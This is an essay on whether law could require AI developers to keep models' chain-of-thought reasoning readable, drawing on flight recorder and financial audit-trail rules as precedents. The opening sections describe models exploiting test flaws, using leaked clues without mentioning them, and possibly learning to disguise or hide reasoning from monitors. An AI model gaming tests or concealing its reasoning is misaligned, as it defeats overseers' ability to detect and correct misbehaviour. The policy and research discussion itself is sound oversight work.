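# Transparency requirements in aviation, finance, credit and vehicle emissions as precedents for keeping AI reasoning readable

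## What it means to require readable AI reasoning

The most capable AI language models are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer a question or take an action. Researchers call these steps the chain of thought. Most of it is in ordinary language, so a person or a second AI model can read it for signs that the first model is cheating, deceiving its user or doing something its developer forbade. AI developers use it this way to oversee their models. But the chain of thought is readable largely as a side effect of how current models work, and changes to a model's design or training can make it unreadable. Whether the law should require developers to keep AI reasoning readable, and how anyone would know if they had complied, are open questions.

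Regulators have faced similar problems before. Airlines, financial firms, lenders and car makers all work under rules that require them to keep a product or a decision open to inspection, which places some burden on them. These rules have existed long enough to show where they work and where firms get around them.

### Why models write out their reasoning

Nearly all leading models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. To produce one token, the network runs all the text so far through a stack of layers. Each layer processes every token in parallel and passes its results to the next layer. Developers fix the number of layers when they design the model, so a single pass can do an enormous number of calculations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. After the top layer, the model outputs a token, which is added to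 the text, and the next pass starts at the bottom layer. Results from the upper layers can reach the lower ones only through that token.

A small problem illustrates the consequence. Five cups stand in a row, and the task is to work out which one is in fourth place after a list of swaps.

| Instruction | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap first and third | C B A D E |
| Swap second and fifth | C E A D B |
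| Swap third and fourth | C E D A B |
| Swap first and second | E C D A B |

The answer is cup A. Each swap acts on the row left by the previous one, and there is no known shortcut that avoids following the changes through. A model may well manage four swaps in one pass, but with several hundred it runs out of layers, because a longer list gives it more to process in parallel without adding layers. If the model writes down the row after each swap, as in the right-hand column, each pass has only one swap to do.

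Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, worked out the general case. Without written steps, a transformer's number of layers limits how many operations it can do in sequence; writing T steps raises that limit to T. Their proof that this makes transformers strictly more powerful relies partly on standard conjectures about computation, but their experiments support the same conclusion. On problems like that of the cups, small models without written steps needed many layers or failed, while models that wrote out the steps needed only a few layers. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, erased the text that models had already written. Small models that had solved such problems at every length tested then did no better than guessing. Larger reasoning models lost between 52 and 82 percentage points of accuracy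 on two sets of competition mathematics problems.

The limit on how much a model can reason without writing it down depends on the model's design. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure it by opaque serial depth, the longest sequence of computing steps a model can take without passing through readable text. For Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized Google model, they calculate an upper bound of 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T steps, where T is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to a total of more than 11,000. In a recurrent network, which carries internal results forward from one token to the next, the depth instead grows in proportion to the length of the text, so such a network could do long reasoning without writing any of it down.

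Even within the usual design, the amount of reasoning that fits into one pass is growing. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimated that, without written reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got half of the tasks right that take a person about three minutes. It also found that the length of task models could do at this success rate had been doubling roughly every 373 days. A later run on the same tasks, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, estimated roughly 15 to 40 minutes for the newer model, but this figure isn't firm because the tasks were too easy for the model.

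### Legible, faithful, monitorable

None of this guarantees that a person can understand the text. He and colleagues note that their theorems hold whether or not the chain of thought is readable or true. "Readable reasoning" covers at least three properties, and a rule that does not distinguish them will be hard to enforce.

Legibility is how easily a person can read and follow the chain of thought. Faithfulness is how far the chain of thought matches the computation that produced the answer. Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell from the available evidence whether a model is misbehaving, so it depends on the monitor as well as the text. The monitor can be a person or a second AI model, and it reads the first model's reasoning, its actions or both.

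An experiment by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, shows that a chain of thought can be legible and easy to monitor without being faithful. For *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), researchers gave models mathematics questions too hard for them to solve, together with a clue that gave away the answer. A model that answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue, which stood in for the kind of conduct an overseer would want to catch. In one of the examples the researchers invented to illustrate the possible outcomes, the clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". In its chain of thought, the model tries the real problem without success, then describes a dream about multiplying 8 by 2. After some more work on the problem, it adds 7 to the 16 and answers 23. This reasoning is legible because anyone can follow it. It is unfaithful by the strict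 standard, since the numbers came from the clue and there was no dream. It is still easy to monitor, because a reader can see at once that 23 did not come from solving the problem.

The real runs supported this. METR had another model, OpenAI's o3, read each question, chain of thought and answer without seeing the clue, and judge whether the first model had used one. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged just under 4% of those that did not. It still caught about 99% when the clues were so simple that the models could use them without writing anything, although the models often did not mention the clue in those cases. When a clue was too complicated to use without written reasoning, the researchers found only three runs out of 21,272 in which a model plausibly hid both its steps and the clue.

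These numbers are encouraging, but they come from 2025 models under artificial conditions. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time until the researchers wrote a special prompt to make it use them. Copying an answer is also much simpler to hide or detect than a plan for sabotage. Researchers also disagree about what such tests measure. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model can leave out a hint without misreporting its reasoning, since a network's internal computation may not translate into a step-by-step story at all. If a statute required only that reasoning be "faithful", a court would have to settle that dispute.

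A monitor can also miss errors in readable reasoning when it has all the evidence it needs to find them. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, asked a panel of three language models to grade other models' analyses of security flaws in computer code. The panel had the code, the chain of thought, the final answer and a reference answer. Human reviewers had found 34 of the analyses wrong, but the panel labelled only four of those 34 as incorrect. In one case it unanimously accepted an explanation of a memory error that misdescribed how the relevant functions work.

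The order of these properties matters to someone drafting a rule. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, treat each property as dependent on the earlier ones. The text must exist and the model must need it for complex reasoning; people must be able to read it; it must match the computation; a monitor must be able to use it to detect harmful behaviour; and it must tell the monitor more than the model's actions alone would. If an early property fails, the later ones are of little use. Legibility is already something of a problem. When OpenAI published examples of misbehaviour by its AI agents, it put "plain-language interpretations" beside the original reasoning.

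### Useful and fragile

The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) makes the best-known case for keeping AI reasoning readable. Its co-authors included researchers from the competing companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

They argue that the chain of thought is useful for two reasons. First, models need to reason in text on hard tasks, for the reasons given above, and the worst harms probably involve hard tasks because sabotage that escapes notice takes planning. Second, models tend to write out their reasoning on easier tasks even though they don't need to, so a monitor can catch some misbehaviour there too, though less dependably. The text is intelligible because developers first train models on vast amounts of human writing, and the models continue to use words roughly as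 people do. Researchers had already found models that exploited flaws in tests while writing phrases as plain as "Let's hack" in their chains of thought.

Korbak and colleagues then describe how a developer could lose this readability, usually without meaning to. After the first stage of training, developers reward reasoning models for correct results, and heavy training of this kind does nothing to keep the reasoning in good English. A developer may also grade the chain of thought itself, for brevity or inoffensive content, which can teach a model to write acceptable text without changing its behaviour. Rewarding final answers for looking good may have a similar effect indirectly, since the same network writes both the answers and the reasoning. A new architecture may also let the model reason in its internal numerical states without needing text, which researchers call latent reasoning.

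They asked developers to build tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the documents that report a model's tests and risks at release) and consider the results when deciding what to train and deploy. They acknowledged that some dangerous acts need little reasoning, that an advanced model might learn to disguise its chain of thought, and that a harmless-looking chain of thought is weak evidence of safety when the model could have reasoned elsewhere. They also warned that a firm commitment to preserve the chain of thought in its present form could block better safety methods, including some that train the reasoning directly. This is a serious difficulty for any statute, because statutes are harder to revise than company policies.

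The industry has accepted the argument in principle. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that monitorability "could be easily lost" and recommends that, "all else equal", developers prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning. It adds that other considerations may override this advice. Such considerations usually arise when a new design would make a model cheaper or more capable. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, and the company released the model the same day. Davies and Bearman take this as a sign that concern for reputation may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

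### A duty to have the property, and a duty to report on it

If voluntary norms give way under competition, the obvious alternative is law, which could impose either of two quite different requirements. A mandated transparency property is a legal requirement that those who make or run a system build it, or keep it, so that outsiders can inspect what it did or why. A duty to publish information requires them only to report. Davies and Bearman, who favour reporting, say that it "would not constrain what developers do, only what they report", which they consider an advantage because it makes the duty easy to accept. But a developer could then comply fully by accurately reporting that nobody can read its new model's reasoning.

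Conversely, a developer might keep a model's chain of thought legible and open to inspectors but show none of it to the public, which may well be better. Korbak and colleagues declined to recommend showing the chain of thought to users because they feared that legal and reputational worries would push developers to train it to look safe. The Frontier Model Forum also declined to recommend public disclosure, for much the same reason.

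Older arguments also support putting the duty on the system itself. *SoK* (2023), a survey of technologies that use logs to make computer systems transparent, observes that operators have information about their systems that outsiders lack and can manipulate disclosure to their advantage. It suggests using security mechanisms to make the information trustworthy. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) describes a related idea from privacy research, which is to build systems so that data leaks are easy to trace and to leave the punishment to existing law.

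*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) offers the nearest thing to a property of AI reasoning that a regulator could specify in advance. Its version of opaque serial depth measures how much sequential computation a model can do between points where it must output tokens whose meaning derives from human-readable training material. An assessor can calculate this before training begins, using the planned architecture, training method and use. Because it is calculated in advance, the measure does not register later training that turns the text into gibberish. A regulator that limited depth would ensure that written reasoning exists, but would need another requirement to ensure its quality.

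A rule that requires AI reasoning to have a property such as legibility or faithfulness still requires developers to share some information, because someone has to check compliance. Davies and Bearman note that outsiders cannot reproduce a developer's scores for these properties without the original chains of thought, and they propose giving access to governments, accredited researchers and other qualified parties.

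Each of the four precedents covers one part of this problem. Aviation authorities require airliners to carry flight recorders that can survive a crash, so that there is a record at all. Financial rules require firms to keep an audit trail, a time-stamped record complete enough for an examiner to reconstruct every entry and change. US lenders must tell people whom they refuse credit the main reasons for the refusal, so a regulator has to determine whether the stated reasons are true. Car makers must pass emissions tests, and since some have sold cars that ran cleanly only when their software recognised the test, regulators have had to find out whether a test shows normal behaviour.

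All four questions apply to a model's chain of thought. Anyone drafting a rule has to decide what to require of developers, how an inspector would check compliance, and how to make compliance worth the expense or lost performance. Researchers call this burden the monitorability tax.

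## Flight recorders: requiring a record and protecting its use

An airliner carries two flight recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, speed and the positions of the controls, and the cockpit voice recorder stores cockpit sounds, including the pilots' conversation. The aircraft doesn't need either one to fly, but regulators require them so that investigators can work out, after an accident, what the aircraft and its crew did. A requirement that a record exist is the simplest kind of mandated transparency property, yet US regulators took three attempts to bring this one into force.

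### From five measurements to 88

Grossi (2006), in *Aviation Recorder Overview*, traces the first flight recorder rule to a series of airline crashes in the early 1940s. Grossi was a recorder specialist at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States. The Civil Aeronautics Board, then the regulator, ordered airlines to carry a recorder, but wartime shortages meant nobody could supply one. The Board postponed the deadline three times and withdrew the rule in 1944. It issued a similar rule in 1947 and withdrew it a year later because no suitable device existed yet. Officials and the industry then spent nine years studying what recorders could do. The third rule, issued in 1957, required recorders on airliners over 12,500 pounds that flew above 25,000 feet, and gave airlines until July 1958 to comply. By then a practical crash-protected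 recorder had been on the market for several years.

In the same decade David Warren, a chemist at a government aeronautical laboratory in Melbourne, built a prototype that recorded speech as well as instrument readings. Warren had worked on the unexplained crashes of the Comet, the first jet airliner, and thought the crew's last words might have explained them. The Australian authorities showed little interest at first, and the pilots' union objected to what it saw as a spy in the cockpit. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had taken over as safety regulator, established in 1960 that recording cockpit speech was feasible. From July 1966 it required jet and turboprop airliners to carry voice recorders, which kept the last 30 minutes of sound.

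The 1957 rule required recorders to plot only altitude, airspeed, heading and vertical acceleration against time. A stylus scratched these onto metal foil that moved at about six inches an hour, so a minute of flight took up about a tenth of an inch. Investigators read the marks through a microscope. According to Grossi, such recorders showed at best what had happened, but not with much certainty why.

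In 1970 the FAA added the aircraft's pitch and roll, the thrust of each engine and the positions of the main controls to the list of what flight recorders must record. The airlines' trade association opposed fitting the new equipment to existing aircraft, arguing that the work was difficult and expensive and that the fleet's useful life would largely be over by 1980. The FAA gave way and applied the new list only to aircraft whose type certificate, the official approval of a design, dated from after September 1969.

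This exemption stayed in force long after the argument for it had ceased to apply. Because it depended on the age of the design, not of the aircraft, manufacturers could keep building Boeing 727s, 737s and Douglas DC-9s under the 1957 requirements. When a United Airlines 737 crashed at Colorado Springs in March 1991, killing all 25 people on board, its recorder held five measurements, and the NTSB could not determine the cause. Four years later, the NTSB noted, US rules still required only those five on older aircraft types. By then a second 737, USAir flight 427, had crashed near Pittsburgh, and its recorder did not show the positions of the control surfaces either.

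The NTSB asked for an urgent refit of every 737 by the end of 1995, but the FAA refused that deadline. The FAA's 1997 rule gave operators of existing airliners until August 2001 to record more measurements, with the number depending on the aircraft's age, and required 88 measurements on airliners built after August 2002. The NTSB attributed both crashes to a rudder that had moved the wrong way, but not until 1999 for the second crash and 2001 for the first.

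Grossi writes that over the 30 years after 1957, investigators repeatedly asked for better recorders and the FAA repeatedly cited cost as its main reason for refusing. The FAA issued rules in 1987 and 1988 requiring major upgrades, after a series of prominent accidents.

### Specifying a record that survives

The 1970 rule also set a range, an accuracy and a recording interval for each measurement. The recorder had to record vertical acceleration four times a second, or once a second if it captured the peaks, and engine thrust every four seconds. It had to run continuously from the start of the take-off roll to the end of the landing roll, and the airline had to keep the last 25 hours of the basic measurements.

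The FAA allowed any recording technique, including data compression, that yielded equivalent information, as long as investigators could read it accurately and promptly after an accident. Recorders have since moved from foil to magnetic tape and then to memory chips.

The survival requirements grew because early recorders kept failing. Manufacturers put many of the first ones in the cockpit area or the wheel well, where impact and fire destroyed them. In the 1960s the FAA moved them as far towards the tail as practical and toughened the tests. Grossi sets out the standards:

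| Test | 1958 data recorder | 1960s data recorder | Recorders by 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | 100 g | 1,000 g for 5 milliseconds | 3,400 g for 6.5 milliseconds |
| Intense fire (1,100°C) | 30 minutes, half covered in flame | 30 minutes, half covered | 30 minutes, fully covered |
| Long, cooler fire (260°C) | None | None | 10 hours |
| Crushing | None | 5,000 pounds for 5 minutes on each axis | Same |
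| Piercing | None | 500 pounds dropped 10 feet onto a quarter-inch point | Same |
| Sea water | 36 hours | 30 days | 30 days, and pressure equal to a depth of 20,000 feet |

The test procedures mattered as much as the numerical limits. Neither of the first two standards described its tests in enough detail for different laboratories to run them the same way, and regulators approved tape recorders whose fire protection turned out to be inadequate. The tape was most vulnerable to long fires, which the tests did not include. After a Lauda Air Boeing 767 broke up over Thailand in 1991, fire destroyed its data tape. Investigators got the missing data from memory chips installed in the engine controls to log faults for maintenance. The chips survived by luck, since they had no crash protection.

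A recorder also needs electricity, and for decades it stopped when the aircraft's supply failed. On Swissair flight 111, which crashed off Nova Scotia in 1998 after the crew reported smoke, both recorders stopped nearly six minutes before impact. American and Canadian investigators asked for a backup supply that would keep the voice recorder running for ten minutes. They also wanted new airliners to carry two combined voice and data recorders, one near the cockpit and one near the tail. The FAA agreed within weeks and promised to propose a rule by the end of that summer, but did not do so until February 2005. The proposal included the ten-minute supply but left out the paired recorders. The US has required backup power for recorders on new aircraft only since 2010.

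The delay had consequences outside the United States. On 29 December 2024, Jeju Air flight 2216, a Boeing 737 built in 2009, landed on its belly at Muan in South Korea, overran the runway and hit a concrete structure, killing 179 of the 181 people on board. Both recorders had stopped about four minutes before the impact, roughly when the crew reported a bird strike and declared an emergency, so neither covers the decisions that investigators most wanted to understand.

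### The bargain with crews

Pilots had a reason to dislike flight recorders, because a recording that helps investigators understand a mistake can also help an employer, a regulator or a prosecutor punish it. Before the 1970 rule, the Air Line Pilots Association, the largest US pilots' union, told the FAA that it supported flight recorders only for preventing similar accidents. It asked for an explicit ban on using them to discipline crews. The FAA put off an answer, saying it would consider the request together with the union's earlier petition about voice recorders.

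US and international rules eventually came to limit how cockpit voice recordings can be used. FAA rules bar the agency from using them to fine pilots or act against their licences. US law forbids the NTSB to publish the audio, though the board may release a transcript of the relevant parts. The law also restricts how parties to a lawsuit can obtain the recording. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention sets the international standards for accident investigation. Under these standards, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and states must keep cockpit recordings from being used for anything else unless a competent authority decides that disclosure would do more good than harm.

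The investigator is also a separate body from the regulator. The NTSB has been independent of the US transport department, which contains the FAA, since 1975. It can therefore find fault with the FAA, as it did after a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 climbing away from Portland, Oregon, on 5 January 2024. NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) gave the probable cause as Boeing's failure to train, guide and oversee its factory workers, and listed the FAA's ineffective surveillance of Boeing as a contributing factor. In South Korea, by contrast, the board that began the Jeju Air investigation belonged to the transport ministry. 95.5 WSB's *South Korean police seek indictments of 7 transport ministry officials* (2026) reported in August that police wanted seven ministry officials charged over the crash.

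The drawback of the NTSB's independence is that it can only make recommendations. The FAA can decline them or take years to respond, as it did over the 737s and Swissair.

The protection for crews is also limited, because the ban on penalties binds only the FAA and covers only voice recordings. When the FAA proposed in 2023 to lengthen those recordings, 37 of the 114 comments raised privacy. The FAA's final rule, *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), summarises them. Unions feared leaks, discipline and lawsuits. The Independent Pilots Association said that other countries already use cockpit recordings in criminal cases, contrary to Annex 13. Some pilots pointed out that a longer recording would expose crews from earlier flights unrelated to the accident.

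The FAA replied that its own restrictions apply to recordings of any length and that nobody had reported it misusing one. It also said that it has no authority over what an airline does with a recording once the airline has the device back, and advised pilots to raise the matter with their employers. This leaves a gap, since an employer can end a pilot's career as effectively as a regulator can.

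The Teamsters union also objected that crews who expect their employer to listen will speak less openly, and some individual commenters thought this self-censorship could itself cause accidents. The rule contains no measurement of whether longer recordings change how pilots talk. Korbak and colleagues had a similar worry about showing users a model's chain of thought.

Concerns about how footage would be used have held back a requirement for cockpit video. Investigators would like to see which switch a pilot touched and what the displays showed. By 2005 the NTSB had recommended a crash-protected recorder that would keep two hours of colour images of the whole cockpit, and a panel of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets international standards, had judged the technology mature. The FAA's proposal that year left cameras out. The Air Line Pilots Association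 opposes them, arguing that better flight data would serve investigators more reliably, that images are easy to misread, and that footage of a crew's last moments would eventually reach the public.

### How recordings get lost

Crews have sometimes erased voice recordings. In April 1979, Trans World Airlines flight 841, a Boeing 727, rolled over and dived from 39,000 feet above Michigan before the pilots regained control and landed. Investigators found 21 of the voice tape's 30 minutes blank and nothing wrong with the recorder. Many voice recorders had an erase button for use on the ground. The captain said he usually pressed it after a flight but did not remember doing so on this one. The NTSB found that hard to accept after such a narrow escape, and it blamed the crew for the dive. The captain disputed that finding for the rest of his life, without the audio that might have cleared him.

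Most lost voice recordings are overwritten, because the recorder runs in a loop that replaces its oldest audio with new. In a crash, the impact cuts the power and preserves the recording. After a less serious event, the aircraft still has power, so the recorder keeps running until somebody switches it off or pulls its circuit breaker.

The cockpit voice recorder on Alaska Airlines flight 1282 recorded over the accident. The airline's manual told crews to pull the recorder's circuit breaker as soon as possible after an accident, but nobody did. The NTSB found that the recording began about 1 hour 20 minutes after the panel blew out, when the aircraft had already been on the ground for more than an hour. The device held two hours of audio, so it must have kept recording for more than three hours after the blowout. The flight data recorder, which had a longer memory, kept everything.

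Investigators could still explain the accident despite the loss, because the physical evidence showed that four bolts were missing and the factory's records showed that nobody had documented the panel's removal. But they could not determine what had gone wrong in the cockpit. The captain and a flight attendant had repeatedly tried and failed to speak over the intercom. Without audio, the NTSB could not tell whether noise alone was responsible or something else had contributed, so it could not tell whether the remedy was new equipment, a new procedure or better training.

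The NTSB had known about this problem for more than 20 years. In 2002 it urged the FAA to require airlines to switch off the voice recorder after any event they must report. The FAA instead issued a notice advising airlines to do so, and recommended it in a 2016 circular. In February 2023 two aircraft nearly collided on a runway at Austin, Texas. Both kept flying, and their recorders overwrote the audio of the incident. The NTSB lists 22 investigations between June 2019 and February 2025 that were hampered by overwritten audio, including the one into the Alaska accident. Ten of them concerned runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it should not be. After the Alaska accident the NTSB again asked the FAA for a requirement. *FAA Issues New Guidance to Prevent CVR Data Loss* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that the FAA responded in July with a safety alert.

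Alaska Airlines changed its procedure so that dispatchers, flight operations staff and maintenance controllers share responsibility for saving the recording. Saving it no longer depends on a crew who have just been through an emergency. This change probably matters more than another reminder to pilots.

### From two hours to 25

A longer recording loop solves much of this without relying on anyone's memory. Flight data recorders had kept 25 hours since the tape era, but voice recorders had only gone from 30 minutes to two hours. Malaysia Airlines flight MH370, which disappeared in 2014, flew on for about seven hours after it left its route, so its voice recorder would have held only the end of the flight even if searchers had found it. According to Claims Journal (2024), ICAO members backed 25-hour voice recorders in 2016 for aircraft built from 2021, to match the flight data recorders. The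 standard, in Annex 6 on the operation of aircraft, applies to commercial aircraft over 27,000 kilograms. The European Union had already adopted an equivalent rule in 2015.

The United States took longer. The NTSB recommended 25-hour recordings in 2018, after an Air Canada crew at San Francisco had lined up to land on a taxiway where other airliners were waiting. The aircraft descended to 100 feet and passed over two of them before climbing. By the time the airline realized how serious the event was, the recorder had overwritten the recording. The FAA proposed a rule in December 2023, a month before the Alaska accident. In May 2024 Congress made the requirement law for larger airliners and set the dates itself, and the FAA published its final rule on 2 February 2026.

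According to the FAA, a 25-hour recorder costs at most $5,209 more than a two-hour one, and sometimes about the same. The agency estimated the total extra cost at $69.7 million, or $6.6 million a year, by applying the higher figure to about 30,000 new aircraft over 20 years. It considered this an overestimate because many of those aircraft would need the longer recorder anyway to fly abroad.

The makers of business jets and small airliners objected mainly to the timetable. Bombardier, Dassault, Embraer, Gulfstream and others said the international standard had never covered their lighter aircraft, so they would need time to certify new equipment. ATR, which makes turboprops, added that recordings would take three to five times as long to download and that operators would have to buy new tools. Gulfstream asked the FAA to count the cost of certification. The FAA said it had no data on that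 cost and mentioned it without giving a figure, but it gave the smaller aircraft more time.

Twenty commenters said the rule was too weak because it did not cover existing aircraft. They included the NTSB and L3Harris, which made the recorder on the Alaska aircraft and stood to gain from a broader rule. The FAA estimated that equipping the existing fleet of 23,273 aircraft would cost about $582 million before discounting, compared with $151 million for all the new aircraft of the next 20 years. Equipping the existing fleet costs more because each aircraft needs a whole new recorder, at about $25,000, while a new aircraft needs only a better version of the recorder it would carry anyway. Congress had already required the larger airliners to be retrofitted by May 2030.

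The rule is taking effect in stages. Aircraft in airline service, and other airliners with 30 or more seats, must have the longer recorder if they were built on or after 16 May 2025. According to a 2026 FAA notice to operators, the requirement extends to newly built heavy aircraft with fewer seats on 2 February 2027. Lighter ones follow in February 2029.

### Why the mandate worked

Flight recorders probably gained acceptance largely because they cost only a few thousand dollars, which is trivial next to the price of an airliner, and because they record systems that would run the same way without them. An AI model's chain of thought, by contrast, is a working part of the model, so keeping it readable can be a much greater burden. Even in aviation, the serious resistance was to the high burden of refitting old aircraft and to the effect on people's privacy.

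Accidents are also hard to hide. Everyone knows when an airliner crashes, and an airline that has lost the recordings has to explain the loss publicly. Recordings are lost most often after near misses, when the aircraft lands safely and few people know that anything happened, which supports this explanation. The NTSB learned of the San Francisco incident 46 hours later, and of a loss of control during a take-off from Austin in 2013 after four days. Rules on recorders therefore have to be combined with rules on reporting incidents, or the recorder will overwrite the evidence before anyone asks for it.

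Airlines also benefit from investigations of each other's accidents, because they fly the same few types of aircraft. The day after the Alaska blowout, the FAA ordered other operators of the same model to inspect the same panel. A crash at one airline also frightens passengers away from the others. Grossi writes that the aviation community understood as early as the 1940s that it would prosper only if the public saw accidents explained quickly and accurately. Many airlines also install a second device, the quick access recorder, which the FAA does not require. Early models stored far more measurements than the mandatory recorder did, and airlines use the data to spot problems before they cause an accident. A recording requirement is much easier to enforce when firms partly want the records themselves.

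It is harder to say how much safer recorders have made flying. The FAA lacked the data to estimate the benefit of longer recordings, and Canada's regulator, which introduced a similar rule in 2019, did not put a monetary value on it either. L3Harris estimated the benefit at $31 million a year, based on the Canadian analysis and assuming that existing aircraft were refitted. The FAA rejected this estimate, saying that nobody can predict a future accident or credit the resulting safety improvements to the voice recorder alone.

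The FAA resorted to a break-even calculation. It valued each death prevented at $13.7 million and concluded that the rule would pay for itself if it prevented five deaths at any time in 20 years. This favors the rule too much, because the FAA discounted the costs at 7% a year but did not discount the benefit. At the same rate, a death prevented in the twentieth year is worth about $3.5 million today, so the rule would have to prevent about 20 deaths in that year to pay for itself, which is still fewer than the number who died at Colorado Springs.

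Accident rates cannot show how much flight recorders improved safety, because jet engines, radar, collision warnings and better training arrived over the same decades, and the accidents that prompted new recorder rules also prompted other reforms. Individual investigations are better evidence, and they suggest that recorders made a real but limited contribution. Investigators explained the Alaska blowout without cockpit audio and found serious safety problems at San Francisco without it. They also explained the two 737 crashes despite poor data, although the first took ten years. But at San Francisco they could not reconstruct how the pilots had made their decisions, coordinated with each other and understood their surroundings, which wreckage and radar tracks reveal little about.

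## Financial audit trails: keeping records complete and unaltered

A flight recorder runs automatically, and the crew can do little to its record except erase it. Financial firms, however, write and store their own records, and their staff may later have reasons to change them. US law therefore requires firms to store records so that any change can be detected, and it holds executives and auditors responsible for what the records contain.

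### Storage that shows every change

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, has had a rule on preserving brokers' records since 1948. The current text of Rule 17a-4, *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* (eCFR), requires brokers to keep ledgers and daily records of trades for six years, and copies of all communications about their business for three.

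In 1997 the SEC let brokers keep these records electronically if they used a format that nobody could rewrite or erase, known as "write once, read many". The SEC's *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements* compares this to burning a CD. Many brokers ran their business on ordinary databases and copied records into a separate archive only to satisfy the rule. The SEC's 2022 *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* lets brokers keep an audit trail instead of using unalterable storage. The trail must include every modification and deletion, the time of each and, where applicable, who made it, with enough information to re-create the original record.

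Suppose that on 3 March a trader buys 10,000 shares at $50.20 for the brokerage's own account. Two days later the price is $48.70, and a clerk changes the entry so that the shares appear to belong to a customer. This moves a loss of $15,000 from the firm to the customer. An ordinary database might hold only the second line of this table:

| Time | User | Action | Account | Shares | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
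| 3 March, 10:02:14 | Trader 17 | Created | Firm's own | 10,000 | $50.20 |
| 5 March, 18:41:09 | Clerk 52 | Modified | Customer 8841 | 10,000 | $50.20 |

If a clerk changes the account on a trade after the trading day, an audit trail keeps both the original entry and the changed one. Unalterable storage also keeps both, because the clerk can only correct the original by adding a second entry. An examiner who asks for all such changes will find this one, along with the clerk's login and the time.

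The trail does not show why the clerk made the change. Traders sometimes book trades to the wrong account by mistake, and an honest correction looks the same as a dishonest one. To tell them apart, the examiner needs the original order, the customer's instructions or the messages between the trader and the clerk, which is a good reason for the rule to cover communications as well as ledgers.

Other kinds of dishonesty leave no trace in the audit trail. The trader could have booked the shares to the customer from the start, or the clerk could have used a colleague's password. Staff can also change a draft before it becomes a final record. WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) points out that the audit trail covers only final records. A broker must keep a daily record of purchases and sales, but not every version of it as trades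 come in. Any rule of this kind has to define when a record becomes final.

Someone with enough access to the system might also edit the trail. The rule requires the system to check automatically that it is storing records completely and accurately, but does not specify how. One well-known method is to compute a short digital fingerprint from each entry and the fingerprint of the entry before it. Altering an old entry then changes every later fingerprint, so anyone with a copy of the latest one can detect the change.

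The rule also requires firms to be able to produce any record immediately, in a form people can read and in a usable electronic format. A senior executive or an unaffiliated third party must sign a promise to supply the records if the firm fails to. A firm that keeps records on an outside company's servers is still responsible for them, and the outside company must file its own undertaking with the SEC.

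### Making people answer for the record

Rule 17a-4 covers brokers, while the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers companies with publicly traded securities and addresses whether their accounts are right in the first place. Congress passed the act after the energy company Enron and the telecommunications company WorldCom collapsed. WorldCom's accountants had made the company look profitable by recording billions of dollars of ordinary running costs as investments, which didn't require altering old entries. Internal auditors led by Cynthia Cooper uncovered the scheme when they found large entries with no supporting documents.

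Section 404 of the Act requires management to assess the company's internal controls over financial reporting every year. These controls are procedures such as having a second person approve an entry or comparing the ledger with bank statements. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also attest to the controls, meaning it gives its own opinion on them. The company must disclose any material weakness, which is a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility that a significant misstatement will reach the financial statements.

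The chief executive and the chief financial officer must also certify each quarterly and annual report. They state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no significant false statements, that they have evaluated the controls, and that they have told the auditors about any fraud by anyone who runs them. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million.

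The Act also made it easier to prosecute people who destroy records. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, shredded large quantities of Enron documents as an SEC investigation approached. A jury convicted the firm under an older law, but the Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005 because the judge had not required the jury to find that Andersen knew it was doing wrong. Sarbanes-Oxley made it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to destroy, alter or falsify a record in order to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not begun. Congress drafted the provision so broadly that prosecutors used it against a fisherman accused of having undersized fish thrown overboard. In 2015 the Supreme Court limited it to objects that record or preserve information.

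If the brokerage in the example belonged to a listed company, its controls should have stopped the clerk from changing the account without a supervisor's approval. The outside auditor would check a sample of such changes for approvals. The sample probably wouldn't include this change, and $15,000 is too little to matter in a large company's accounts. But if approvals were missing throughout the sample, the auditor would have to consider whether the controls had a material weakness. If the clerk heard about an investigation and deleted the messages, the deletion would be a crime in itself.

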